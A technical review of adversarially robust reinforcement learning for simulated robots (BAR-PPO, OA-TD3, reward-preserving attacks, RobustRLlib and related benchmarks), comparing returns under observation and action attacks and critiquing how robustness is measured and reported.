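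The proof assumes that the gradients are bounded and have limited noise, and that both the gradients and the mix of visited states and actions change smoothly. It also assumes that the adversary's problem is strongly convex, meaning that its objective is bowl-shaped within the allowed box. Li, Lv and colleagues acknowledge that smoothness and strong convexity may not strictly hold for deep networks, and add that weaker conditions could replace them.

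Strong convexity is a serious problem for a Gaussian policy. The objective in the proof is an estimated return times the log-probability of the recorded action. If the policy's mean is roughly linear in the readings and its spread is fixed, that log-probability is dome-shaped. With positive returns, the objective is dome-shaped too, so its lowest point lies on the edge of the box. On Walker2d, 17 readings determine six torques, so the readings can move in at least 11 independent directions without changing any torque, and the objective has no curvature along those directions.

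The theorem also applies to plain gradient ascent on data collected under attack, while the PPO version uses clean data and a clipped objective. Li, Lv and colleagues treat the proof as support for their explanation rather than as their main result.

### BARPO: an adversary with a different aim

Their remedy is bilevel ARPO (BARPO). Its adversary searches, as SA-PPO does, for the false reading $\hat s_t^*$ with the largest KL divergence, rather than trying to lower the return. SA-PPO then penalizes that divergence, whereas BARPO's actor maximizes PPO's clipped objective with the probability ratio $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid\hat s_t^*)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$. This lets the actor respond differently to a false reading than to the true one, as long as good actions stay likely.

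Suppose a recorded torque of 0.5 turned out badly. The policy's mean is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and false readings can move the mean anywhere between 0.15 and 0.4. ARPO's adversary moves it to 0.4, which makes the bad torque 1.45 times as likely, so the actor learns to avoid that response. BARPO's adversary moves it to 0.15 because that is the larger shift. This makes the bad torque only 0.36 times as likely, so PPO's clip removes the gradient and the actor learns nothing from the sample. BARPO's adversary is weaker because it sometimes picks a harmless reading like this one.

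The experiments support BARPO better than the theorem meant to justify its new aim does. The theorem shows that if an adversary lowers the return by small gradient steps, the drop in return is at least proportional to the resulting shift in the policy's output, as long as the shift is small. But this doesn't imply that the reading that shifts the output most does much harm. The MAD attack, which searches for the largest shift, lowered standard PPO's return on Walker2d only from 4,662 to 4,507, while PA-AD lowered it to 336.

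BAR-PPO, the complete method, adds PPO's ordinary clipped objective $L$ to $L_{\text{BAR}}$, the objective at the false readings, so its actor maximizes $L(\theta)+\beta L_{\text{BAR}}(\theta)$. (The paper writes $\beta$ as $\kappa$, which in this report is PPO's clip range.) With $\beta = 1$, the two objectives have equal weight, as with $\omega = 0.5$ in OA-PPO, and $\beta = 0.3$ corresponds to an $\omega$ of about 0.77.

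An ablation separates the new adversary from the guidance. The table gives nominal return, then the lowest return under the six attacks:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| ARPO | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| ARPO with PPO guidance | 3,699 / 1,130 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,997 / 1,086 | 5,390 / 1,185 |
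| BARPO without guidance | 3,675 / 1,037 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 3,647 / 2,659 |
| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adding PPO guidance to ARPO, with the adversary unchanged, restores most of the nominal return that ARPO lost. On Walker2d it also nearly doubles the lowest return under attack. Because this one change improves both scores so much, poor optimization, rather than a trade-off between the two, must have caused much of ARPO's loss of nominal return on that robot. Guidance clearly lowers the return under attack only on Ant.

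Changing the adversary without adding guidance also raises both scores on every robot, though the gain under attack on Hopper is tiny. This is the best evidence that ARPO's choice of adversary caused some of its loss. ARPO also lacks the ordinary PPO objective, so it has no direct limit on how far the policy's response to correct readings can move in one update. That could have caused some of the loss too, but BARPO without guidance has no such limit either and loses much less.

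### The price of more robustness

BAR-PPO doesn't remove the trade-off. Li, Lv and colleagues varied the weight $\beta$, again reporting nominal return and the lowest return under attack:

| Weight $\beta$ | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,133 / 749 | 5,596 / 439 |
| 0.3 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,557 / 1,413 |
| 1.0 | 3,843 / 3,436 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

On HalfCheetah, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers nominal return by 6% and more than quadruples return under attack. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowers nominal return by another 21% and raises return under attack by only 8%. On Hopper, the trade-off doesn't appear, because a weight of 0.3 gives higher returns than 0.1 or 1.0 both nominally and under attack.

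Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Poor optimization can greatly reduce nominal return, but even when training works well, more robustness can still lower it.

### Seventeen agents per method

Li, Lv and colleagues also compared BAR-PPO with SA-PPO, RADIAL-PPO and WocaR-PPO, the three earlier defences against false observations. They trained 17 agents per method and reported the median agent's results over 50 episodes. The strength $\epsilon$ was 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker2d and 0.15 on the other two robots. In every row of the table, the lowest return across the six attacks comes from RS, SA-RL or PA-AD.

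| Robot and method | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 3,081 | 756 | 79 | 823 |
| Hopper, SA-PPO | 3,518 | 1,407 | 1,476 | 1,286 |
| Hopper, RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 | 1,307 | 993 | 1,696 |
| Hopper, WocaR-PPO | 3,629 | 1,171 | 1,452 | 2,124 |
| Hopper, BAR-PPO | 3,684 | 1,340 | 1,728 | 1,908 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4,662 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,875 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
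| Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO | 2,531 | 1,239 | 426 | 1,353 |
| Walker2d, WocaR-PPO | 4,226 | 3,358 | 2,385 | 1,064 |
| Walker2d, BAR-PPO | 4,732 | 4,646 | 4,285 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 5,048 | 1,049 | −213 | −69 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO | 4,780 | 2,727 | 1,443 | 1,551 |
| HalfCheetah, RADIAL-PPO | 4,739 | 1,327 | 1,522 | 1,968 |
| HalfCheetah, WocaR-PPO | 4,723 | 3,302 | 2,270 | 2,498 |
| HalfCheetah, BAR-PPO | 4,837 | 4,265 | 3,894 | 3,181 |
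| Ant, PPO | 5,381 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 5,367 | 4,396 | 4,227 | 2,355 |
| Ant, RADIAL-PPO | 4,358 | 3,742 | 2,364 | 3,261 |
| Ant, WocaR-PPO | 4,069 | 3,176 | 1,868 | 1,830 |
| Ant, BAR-PPO | 5,024 | 4,171 | 3,367 | 2,825 |

Most of these defences against false observations lose little nominal return, and on Hopper all of them beat PPO. SA-PPO loses at most about 5%, and BAR-PPO at most 7%. The exceptions are RADIAL-PPO, which loses 46% on Walker2d and 19% on Ant, and WocaR-PPO, which loses 24% on Ant.

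BAR-PPO has the highest worst score on all four robots. Its lead is convincing on Walker2d, where it scores 2,699 and the next-best method scores 1,064. On Hopper, it scores 1,340 to SA-PPO's 1,286, a gap of only about 1.3 combined standard errors even when counting only the variation between episodes.

On Ant, BAR-PPO has the highest worst-case score, although it isn't the best method under any of the three strong attacks. SA-PPO leads under SA-RL, where it scores 4,227 to BAR-PPO's 3,367, and under RS, while RADIAL-PPO leads under PA-AD. BAR-PPO's worst case is the highest because each of the other methods does badly under at least one attack. Someone who expected attacks like SA-RL would prefer SA-PPO on this robot, and SA-PPO also has a higher nominal return than BAR-PPO.

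Training 17 agents makes it less likely that a method benefits from one lucky run. But Li, Lv and colleagues chose the median agent by its nominal return and its returns under the four attacks that need less computation, and ran the learned attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, only against that agent. Each score under the learned attacks therefore depends on a single training run, and the reported deviations describe differences between episodes, not between agents. RADIAL-PPO trained for about four million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, following its official code, while the other defences trained for two million.

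### Reward-preserving attacks

BARPO weakens the adversary by changing its aim. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) keep the aim of lowering the return but adapt the attack's strength to each state. In their example, the agent has to cross a narrow bridge to finish the task. If the adversary blinds it there, no policy can succeed and the agent has nothing to learn. On open ground, the same attack may do little harm.

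An attack preserves a share $\alpha$ of the reward if, for every state and action, the best policy adapted to that attack can still get

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big[Q_{\text{nominal}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

All three values assume the best possible policy for their own conditions. If an agent on the bridge could earn 100 without an attack and 0 under the strongest one, $\alpha = 0.7$ means that the agent must still be able to earn at least 70 under the attack. If the value fell in proportion to the strength of the attack, the rule would allow 30% of the maximum strength in every state. The allowed strength varies between states because attacks start to reduce the value at different strengths.

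The right-hand side is a weighted average of nominal and worst-case value, so $\alpha$ acts much like the weight $\omega$. At $\alpha = 0.7$, the agent switches to a safer route roughly when worst-case value rises by more than $0.7/0.3 \approx 2.3$ times the loss in nominal value.

A grid-world example in the paper supports the view that robustness itself reduces nominal return. Value iteration under the strongest changes to the dynamics produces an agent that avoids the path to the goal. Poor training can't explain this result, because the method uses a known model and no neural network. With reward-preserving attacks at $\alpha = 0.3$, the agent reaches the goal.

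The deep-learning version uses SAC rather than TD3 or PPO. Because the optimal values for a robot are unknown, it instead estimates the values of a reference policy that lags behind the current one. It computes the direction of the false reading from a gradient through the critic and the actor. Another critic takes the attack's strength as an input, and the algorithm uses it to test 40 strengths and find the largest that preserves the required share. The algorithm then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that limit, so that the critic is also trained on other strengths.

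Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a trained SAC agent on HalfCheetah, with attacks on observations only. The attacks could change the observation vector by a length of at most 0.5. This limit covers all the sensor errors together, so it isn't comparable with an $\epsilon$ that limits each one separately. The returns are plotted but not tabulated. Every agent trained with reward-preserving attacks kept a strong nominal return. Against test attacks of length 0.2, values of $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.8 worked best, and 0.7 was best across the whole range of strengths. The agent trained with $\alpha = 0.7$ also beat agents trained against attacks of random strength, with and without an attack. Agents trained at one fixed strength did well mainly near that strength.

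Training with large fixed attack strengths made nominal return collapse, even though the agents started from a policy with a high return. Either the attack changed which policy was best, or it left too little reward to learn from. The high starting return rules out the explanation that the agents got stuck before learning a good policy.

A TD3 version would need one change, to how the strength critic weights samples. The critic weights each sample by the probability of the recorded action under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. This ratio has no meaning for a policy that outputs a single action. It could instead use the action probabilities given by TD3's exploration noise, but the experiments don't include this.

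### Why OA-TD3 and OA-PPO report no loss

ARPO had nominal losses of 32% to 72%, whereas Nie and colleagues found no nominal loss for OA-TD3 or OA-PPO. The experiments differ in several ways, so these results don't necessarily contradict each other.

One difference is the kind of perturbation. The attacks on OA-TD3 and OA-PPO perturb the action, so the policy still receives correct observations and can respond to the effects of each attack. A policy that defends against false observations may have to react less to its sensors, even when they are right. A false observation can also change a torque by far more than the 0.2 that Nie and colleagues allowed on Walker2d. Still, robustness to action attacks can also reduce nominal return, as the motor example shows.

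A more direct explanation is that both OA methods give nominal return a fixed share of the objective. That share is about half in OA-TD3, whereas ARPO without guidance gives nominal return no weight ($\omega = 0$). When Li, Lv and colleagues added guidance, in the form of the ordinary PPO objective, ARPO lost at most 10% of its nominal return on any of the four robots. ARPO with guidance is therefore a fairer comparison for the OA methods, and under that comparison the apparent contradiction mostly disappears.

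Tuning can hide much of the remaining loss in nominal return. On Ant, BAR-PPO has a nominal return of 5,557 with the weight $\beta = 0.3$, slightly above PPO's 5,381, but 5,024 with $\beta = 1$. A paper could therefore show either no loss or a loss of 7%, depending on which weight it reported. Nie and colleagues tuned $\epsilon$ and $\omega$ for each task, so their results show only that some settings avoid a visible loss, not that robust training does so in general.

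The OA-PPO results are also too noisy to exclude a modest loss. Within about two combined standard errors, its nominal return could be 11% lower than PPO's on Hopper, 12% lower on Walker2d and 17% lower on Ant. This much noise would hide losses the size of BAR-PPO's, which are 4% on HalfCheetah and 7% on Ant.

None of these points explains a gain as large as OA-TD3's on HalfCheetah. If TD3 had found the best nominal policy, no robust method could beat it in the absence of an attack. Standard training evidently stops well short of that policy, so a change in training could raise both nominal and robust return. To separate such gains from any nominal return lost to robustness, one could train OA-TD3 at several values of $\omega$ from 0 to 1, with projection turned off and the same amount of tuning at each value. At $\omega = 1$ the actor ignores the worst-case critic, so the comparison would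 include ordinary TD3 as a baseline.

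## Comparing variants on robustness, sample efficiency and computing time

On Walker2d, SA-PPO's lowest return under attack is 2,468 in the original tests by Zhang and colleagues, 997 in the comparison by Li, Lv and colleagues, and 281 in the one by Nakanishi and colleagues. All three used the same training penalty, but the attacks and the trained agents differed. Comparing two variants' scores is therefore of little use unless they come from the same tests, and even then the tests can favor one variant.

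### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The experiments behind the main variants have similar robots but few other settings in common:

| Comparison | Agents trained per method | Score reported | Environment steps | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OA-TD3 and TD3 | at least 10 | mean | 1 million | Min-OA-Q |
| OA-PPO and PPO | at least 10 | mean | 2 million | Min-OA-Q |
| SA-PPO and PPO (2020) | at least 15 | one agent, with medians plotted separately | 2 million, or 10 million for Humanoid | RS and MAD combined |
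| BAR-PPO and earlier defences | 17 | median agent | 2 million, or about 4 million for RADIAL-PPO | learned attacks |
| M2TD3 and TD3 | 10 | mean | 2 to 5 million | worst of up to 1,000 physics settings |

Ranking methods by their mean, median or best agent can give different results. Suppose five agents trained with method A score 900, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 4,800 under attack, while five trained with method B score 1,600, 1,650, 1,700, 1,750 and 1,800. Method A has the higher mean, 1,800 to 1,700, and by far the best single agent. Method B has the higher median, 1,700 to 1,100. Someone who can train only one agent would probably prefer B. The best agent's score matters only to someone who can train several agents and attack each of them before choosing one.

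A shared $\epsilon$ doesn't guarantee equal attacks either. As with OA-PPO, the effect of an action attack depends on whether its push is added before or after the software clips the torque. Chen and colleagues include one attack of each kind in their benchmark. For observation attacks, $\epsilon$ is usually a fraction of each sensor's spread. If that spread is calculated from each policy's own data, a policy that runs faster and at more varied speeds will face larger errors in metres per second at the same $\epsilon$.

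Tuning also takes samples and time, which papers usually leave out of the training figures they report. If Nie and colleagues tried three values each of $\epsilon$ and $\omega$ on Walker2d, one seed per setting would have taken about 49 hours, while one run of TD3 at its default settings takes under two. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of tuning runs or hours, then report results from new seeds.

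### Attacks built differently from the defence

A defence should be tested with attacks that use different methods from its own. Testing it with an attack that repeats its training objective, as MAD does for SA-PPO, mostly shows that the training worked.

Min-OA-Q has a similar weakness when it is used to test OA-TD3 and OA-PPO. Its critic learns with the same adversary-aware operator as theirs, and it also finds its pushes by PGD. Every policy gets its own attack critic, so the attack isn't tuned to the OA methods, but attack and defence could still share a blind spot, like the push that PGD missed in the motor example. Training can steer the actor towards actions whose danger PGD cannot detect. A test that also relies on PGD would then miss the danger too, and it would overstate the robustness of the defended policy more than that of the undefended one.

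The way the attack critic collects data may leave other gaps. It starts with a buffer of noisy episodes without attacks, then always applies the push it currently rates as worst, with no exploration noise, so it may settle on the first harmful pattern it finds. Its target also adds TD3's smoothing noise to the policy's actions, although the policy under test acts without noise. Nie and colleagues don't say how many steps each attack critic trains for, and longer training could lower every score under Min-OA-Q.

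The most useful additional test would be to train an adversary with its own policy network against the finished policy, using PPO or TD3. SA-RL and PA-AD already use such adversaries to perturb observations.

A much cruder attack would hold one push constant for a whole episode, which requires no critic. On Walker2d, trying all 64 combinations of full-strength pushes for 20 episodes each takes at most 1.28 million steps. A constant push is weaker than the best possible attack, but it resembles the effect of a badly calibrated motor, and the search can't fail because of a misleading gradient.

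When a policy is tested against several attacks, its natural score is its lowest average return under any of them, since an attacker would choose the most harmful one. But picking the lowest of several noisy averages exaggerates the damage. If six attacks are equally strong and each average has a standard error of 200, the lowest will on average be about 250 points too low. Choosing the worst attack on one set of episodes and reporting the policy's average return under it on another set avoids this bias.

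Glossop and colleagues compared PPO and SAC with RARL and with RAP, a version of RARL that trains against a population of adversaries. They tested the methods on a cart and pole, using disturbances unrelated to any defence. RARL and RAP had no consistent advantage. PPO kept almost its ideal score when a sudden, lasting force of up to 5 newtons disturbed its actions. In another experiment, they trained PPO and RAP for a million steps under various levels of white noise. Agents trained without noise usually did best, even in noisy tests, and training PPO for longer did not change this.

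Their scoring may hide some failures, however, because they divide each episode's return by the number of steps it lasted. An agent that earns 0.9 per step and falls after 50 steps gets the same score as one that earns 0.9 per step for all 250. A cart with a pole is also much simpler than a walking robot, so the result isn't evidence that defences for walking robots are useless. It is still a reason to include unrelated disturbances in a test.

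### Samples and hours

The number of environment steps measures how much experience an algorithm needs, while training time also depends on how much computation each step takes. OA-TD3 and OA-PPO search for harmful pushes throughout training, so the two measures can favor different methods. Nie and colleagues measured these times on a machine with an RTX 3090 graphics card:

| Robot and base algorithm | Base algorithm, full run | OA version, same steps | OA version, until it matches nominal return | Steps to match |
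|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, TD3 | 1.87 h | 5.41 h | 2.70 h | 501,000 |
| Hopper, TD3 | 2.10 h | 5.48 h | 2.31 h | 425,000 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 2.10 h | 5.52 h | 2.35 h | 429,000 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 1.60 h | 3.05 h | 1.48 h | 978,000 |
| Ant, PPO | 1.75 h | 3.20 h | 2.35 h | 1,480,000 |

OA-TD3 takes 2.6 to 2.9 times as long as TD3 for the same number of steps. On Walker2d, it matched TD3's nominal return with half the samples but took 44% more time. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, it used about 43% as many samples as TD3 but took 10% to 12% more time. OA-PPO matched PPO slightly sooner on Walker2d but took 34% longer on Ant.

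The paper's table of settings lists one million steps for PPO, while the main text gives two million for most tasks. These figures show that the main text is right. OA-PPO took 1.48 hours for 978,000 steps on Walker2d, so at the same speed its full run of 3.05 hours covered about 2.02 million. The Ant times also imply about two million steps. With a budget of one million, OA-PPO could not have matched PPO at step 1,480,000.

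OA-TD3 adds about 12.7 milliseconds per step and OA-PPO about 2.6, but much of OA-PPO's extra time may be unnecessary. Over a rollout of 2,048 steps, it adds up to 5.3 seconds. The OA-TD3 times suggest that a critic gradient takes roughly half a millisecond, so about 10,000 gradients could be computed in that time. One search over the whole rollout needs only 15 to 20. Fitting the critic takes some of the time, but the code probably also repeats the search for every minibatch in each of PPO's ten passes. The recorded actions don't change between passes, so the actor's update needs only one search per rollout if the worst-case critic is fully updated first.

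A single timing is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues trained PPO on Walker2d for two million steps with three seeds on an H100, a faster graphics card, and measured 0.80 ± 0.29 hours. Nie and colleagues don't report a spread, and OA-PPO's saving of 0.12 hours (7.5%) on Walker2d could easily be chance.

### Why first reaching a score is a noisy measure

The number of steps a method needs to match a baseline depends on a single point of a noisy learning curve. Suppose a policy's true return has levelled off 100 points below the baseline, and each evaluation has a random error of about 100 points. Each evaluation then has a 16% chance of reaching the baseline, and the chance that at least one of ten does is 82%. The method would probably be counted as matching the baseline even though its true return is 100 points lower.

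The comparison also counts all of the baseline's steps, although TD3's return may have reached its final level well before the last one. If it first got there after 700,000 steps, OA-TD3 would save 28% of the samples on Walker2d, not half. PPO's learning rate falls steadily to zero over its two-million-step run, and a run whose learning rate reached zero at one million steps might do nearly as well. OA-PPO's result at 978,000 steps should be compared with that shorter run.

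A fairer comparison would require both methods to stay above the target for several evaluations in a row and would report the result for each seed, including seeds that never meet this requirement. The average height of the learning curve is less sensitive to luck because it uses every evaluation.

Matching nominal return does not show that a policy is robust. Nie and colleagues measured OA-TD3's returns under attack after the full million steps, which took 5.41 hours on Walker2d. They don't report how robust the policy was at step 501,000, the point used to measure the saving in samples.

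In those 5.41 hours, one could also train nearly three TD3 policies and keep the best. TD3's nominal return on Walker2d was 3,953 ± 358. Assuming roughly normally distributed runs, the best of three would average about 4,900 if 358 is a standard error over ten runs, which is above OA-TD3's mean of 4,725, but only about 4,260 if 358 is the standard deviation. Choosing the policy with the best nominal return would not necessarily help under attack.

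### Ranking TD3 against PPO

Choosing between TD3 and PPO as a base requires comparing computing time as well as step counts. In Nie and colleagues' experiments on Walker2d, standard TD3 scored 3,953 with half as many steps as PPO needed to score 4,324, but PPO finished sooner, in 1.60 hours compared with 1.87. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with SAC, which took 1.60 hours for one million steps, twice as long as PPO took for two million.

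Whether sample efficiency or computing time matters more depends on where the experience comes from. On a physical robot with Hopper's control interval of 8 milliseconds, a million steps would take 2.2 hours of continuous hopping, not counting falls and resets. OA-TD3 matches TD3 after 425,000 steps, which would save about 77 minutes of hopping but add about 13 minutes of computing. A parallel simulator generates steps very quickly. Chen and colleagues trained PPO on 4,096 simulated copies of a humanoid robot at once, for about 147 million steps in total. Halving the number of steps helps much less there if each one needs three times the computation.

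Which methods score higher also depends on the task. In tests by Chen and colleagues, off-policy methods generally scored higher on the MuJoCo walking and running tasks, while on-policy methods scored higher on a maze and a car-racing game. They suggest that walking tasks give frequent rewards, which makes old transitions worth reusing. The off-policy methods they tested were based on SAC, so the result is only weak evidence about TD3.

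### RobustRLlib

RobustRLlib, a library by Chen and colleagues, applies the same tests to many defences. It has 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones, and its evaluation covers 273 perturbation configurations. For the standard tasks, they trained five agents per method and ran each agent for 20 episodes per configuration. They rescaled returns so that a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On Walker2d, one point on this scale equals about 46 points of return.

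The main test covers 220 configurations at four levels of severity. For the walking and running robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. Both the robust and the standard methods got worse as the changes grew. The robust methods as a group scored 10.3 points more at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the most severe.

Part of this lead comes from which algorithms are in each group. Four of the six standard algorithms learn offline, from a fixed dataset, while six of the 14 robust methods in this test learn online, by interacting with the simulator. An appendix separates the two effects by also comparing methods with their own base algorithms. The table gives these gains in points, with 95% intervals:

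| Family of robust methods | Gain over own base | Gain over the average standard method |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning objective or data | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 (7.2 to 11.8) |
| Online, perturbed simulator | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 (7.3 to 11.8) |
| Offline, learned model of the dynamics | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 (7.9 to 11.7) |

The first row contains ATLA-PPO, ATLA-SA-PPO and RSC-SAC. ATLA-SA-PPO combines ATLA's learned adversary with the SA penalty and gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps. RSC-SAC rewrites stored experience to remove misleading correlations. In the second row, RARL-PPO and DR-SAC (SAC with domain randomization) are the methods with a matching base. All the methods in the third row build on the same offline learner, so three quarters of their apparent gain comes from a good base algorithm.

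The gains of ATLA-PPO and ATLA-SA-PPO also reflect unequal training, since both got about five million agent steps, while standard PPO and RARL-PPO got two million. Chen and colleagues point out that the original ATLA paper used the same budgets. This makes the two comparisons consistent but not fair. A PPO run of five million steps, and another with the same memory, would show how much the adversary itself adds.

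The main test mostly measures robustness to changed physics. Only eight of its 220 configurations use an adversary that alters actions, all of them in mazes, and none uses one that alters observations. The test favors DR-SAC, because for the walking and running robots it trained on random changes of up to 10% in the same three properties that the test varies, although the test's higher levels go beyond that range.

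### Intended and actual strengths

A second test compares different kinds of disturbance. It uses 22 settings on Hopper, each once for online and once for offline methods, which gives 44 configurations. Among the online methods, DR-SAC did best under changed dynamics and delayed actions, while ATLA-SA-PPO did best under disturbed observations and disturbed actions, although it was designed only for false observations. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method targets does not reliably predict where it will do best.

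This is evidence against choosing a defence by its label, but it comes almost entirely from one robot, and the attacks were fairly mild. The action attacks added noise or a constant offset, or opposed the chosen torque by up to 0.10 after clipping or 0.20 before it. None used a critic to search for harmful perturbations, as Min-Q does. The only adversarial attack on observations was MAD, at strengths of 0.02 and 0.05. ATLA-SA-PPO had already been trained on Hopper at a strength of 0.075, with a penalty that targets the same kind of perturbed observation. This similarity between training and test may explain part of its lead under observation attacks, but not its lead under action attacks.

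Combined disturbances were much harder. Chen and colleagues tested Hopper with changed friction, mass and motor strength, occasional shoves, noisy torques and delayed actions all at once. ATLA-SA-PPO, their strongest online method, fell below half of its nominal score. Delays of one or two control steps alone lowered the tested policies' scores by about two thirds. A delayed torque can be wrong by far more than the $\epsilon$ used in action attacks, so attacks with a small $\epsilon$ do not cover this common fault.

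They also compared five PPO-based methods on two more realistic robots, with three seeds and equal numbers of training steps. Here ATLA-PPO's step count included the adversary's training as well as the agent's. SPiDR-PPO trains on randomized physics and adds a penalty where its predictions of the next state disagree. When a robot arm had to open a drawer, DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. However, 84% of SPiDR-PPO's episodes stayed within the limit on joint strain and none of DR-PPO's did, a difference that would not have appeared in a table of returns.

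RobustRLlib provides little evidence for comparing robust variants of TD3. It includes TD3+BC, an offline version of TD3 that keeps the actor close to the actions in its dataset, as a standard reference rather than a defence. It does not include M2TD3, OA-TD3, OA-PPO, WocaR-PPO or BAR-PPO, so its results cannot confirm or refute the claims made for those methods.

### RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium

M2TD3 fits better into an earlier suite, *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024). The suite has six MuJoCo tasks and lets an algorithm read and set physical parameters such as masses. Its default ranges follow those of the M2TD3 experiments, with one, two or three unknown parameters per task. A second set of tasks applies external forces, as in RARL. Fixed ranges would avoid the possible mismatch in the AD-RRL comparison, but these give M2TD3 an advantage because its developers chose the original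 ranges.

Zouitine and colleagues provide four robust baselines, choosing only methods that can train across the whole range of dynamics. They argue that methods restricted to one reference law have better mathematical foundations but perform worse because they can't use experience from the other laws. This selection rule would exclude RTD3. It also makes the suite poorly suited to comparing M2TD3 with OA-TD3, which trains on unperturbed dynamics.

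Robust-Gymnasium is broader, with over 60 tasks, and it can also disturb the reward. Besides random noise and ordinary adversaries, it offers an attack that uses a large language model. The model receives a description of the task, the current state and the reward, and outputs a false state for the agent to observe. Unlike Min-OA-Q, this attack is independent of the defences, because it shares no critic or gradient search with any of them. It may still be weak, since a language model may be bad at predicting which false joint angle would topple a robot.

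*Robust Gymnasium* reports that existing algorithms often perform poorly on difficult tasks even when only one part of the loop is disturbed. RobustRLlib likewise found that robust methods lose much of their score as disturbances grow. According to Chen and colleagues, Robust-Gymnasium and RRLS each evaluated four robust algorithms, far fewer than now exist. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both libraries as promising but young, with few users so far. Researchers proposing new defences therefore still tend to choose their own attacks and baselines.

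### Reporting uncertainty

Two agents trained by the same algorithm with different random seeds can get very different returns. Each training run therefore provides one sample of the algorithm's performance, no matter how many episodes are used to evaluate the trained agent.

Suppose the true returns of trained agents have a standard deviation of 400, and episodes by one agent have a standard deviation of 1,000. With five agents and 20 episodes each, the standard error of the overall mean is

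$$\sqrt{\frac{400^2}{5}+\frac{1000^2}{100}} \approx 205$$

Treating all 100 episodes as independent would give a standard error of about 108, making the result look almost twice as precise as it is. With five agents, the standard error would still be 179 even if the number of episodes were unlimited.

The intervals in RobustRLlib's appendix take this into account. Chen and colleagues compute them with a stratified bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the trained agents:

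1. Average each agent's 20 episodes, so that it contributes one number per configuration.
2. For each method and task, draw five agents at random from the five trained ones, allowing repeats. Use the same draw for every configuration of that task.
3. Recompute the gain from the drawn agents.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Step 2 uses the same draw of agents for every configuration because an agent that fails when gravity is 30% stronger will probably also fail when it is 40% stronger. Drawing agents separately for each configuration would average out the differences between agents and make the interval too narrow.

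Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few agents. With five agents, one task and roughly normal returns, the interval would be more than a third narrower than a standard t-interval. The problem is smaller for the gains in the appendix, which average over several tasks and, in most cases, several methods. The intervals also reflect only random variation between training runs, so a different choice of robots or disturbances could move a gain outside its interval.

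It is also better to calculate an interval for the difference between two methods than to check whether their separate intervals overlap, because two methods can differ clearly even when their 95% intervals overlap a little. Some differences are too small to be worth pursuing. For example, OA-TD3 leads TD3-Noise by 108 points on Walker2d under Min-OA-Q. Bringing a lead of that size to two combined standard errors would take about 850 agents per method if the reported errors are standard errors over ten runs, or about 85 if they are standard deviations. With each agent's score, which Nie and colleagues don't provide, readers could tell which kind of error was reported and calculate the median, the worst run and the interval themselves.
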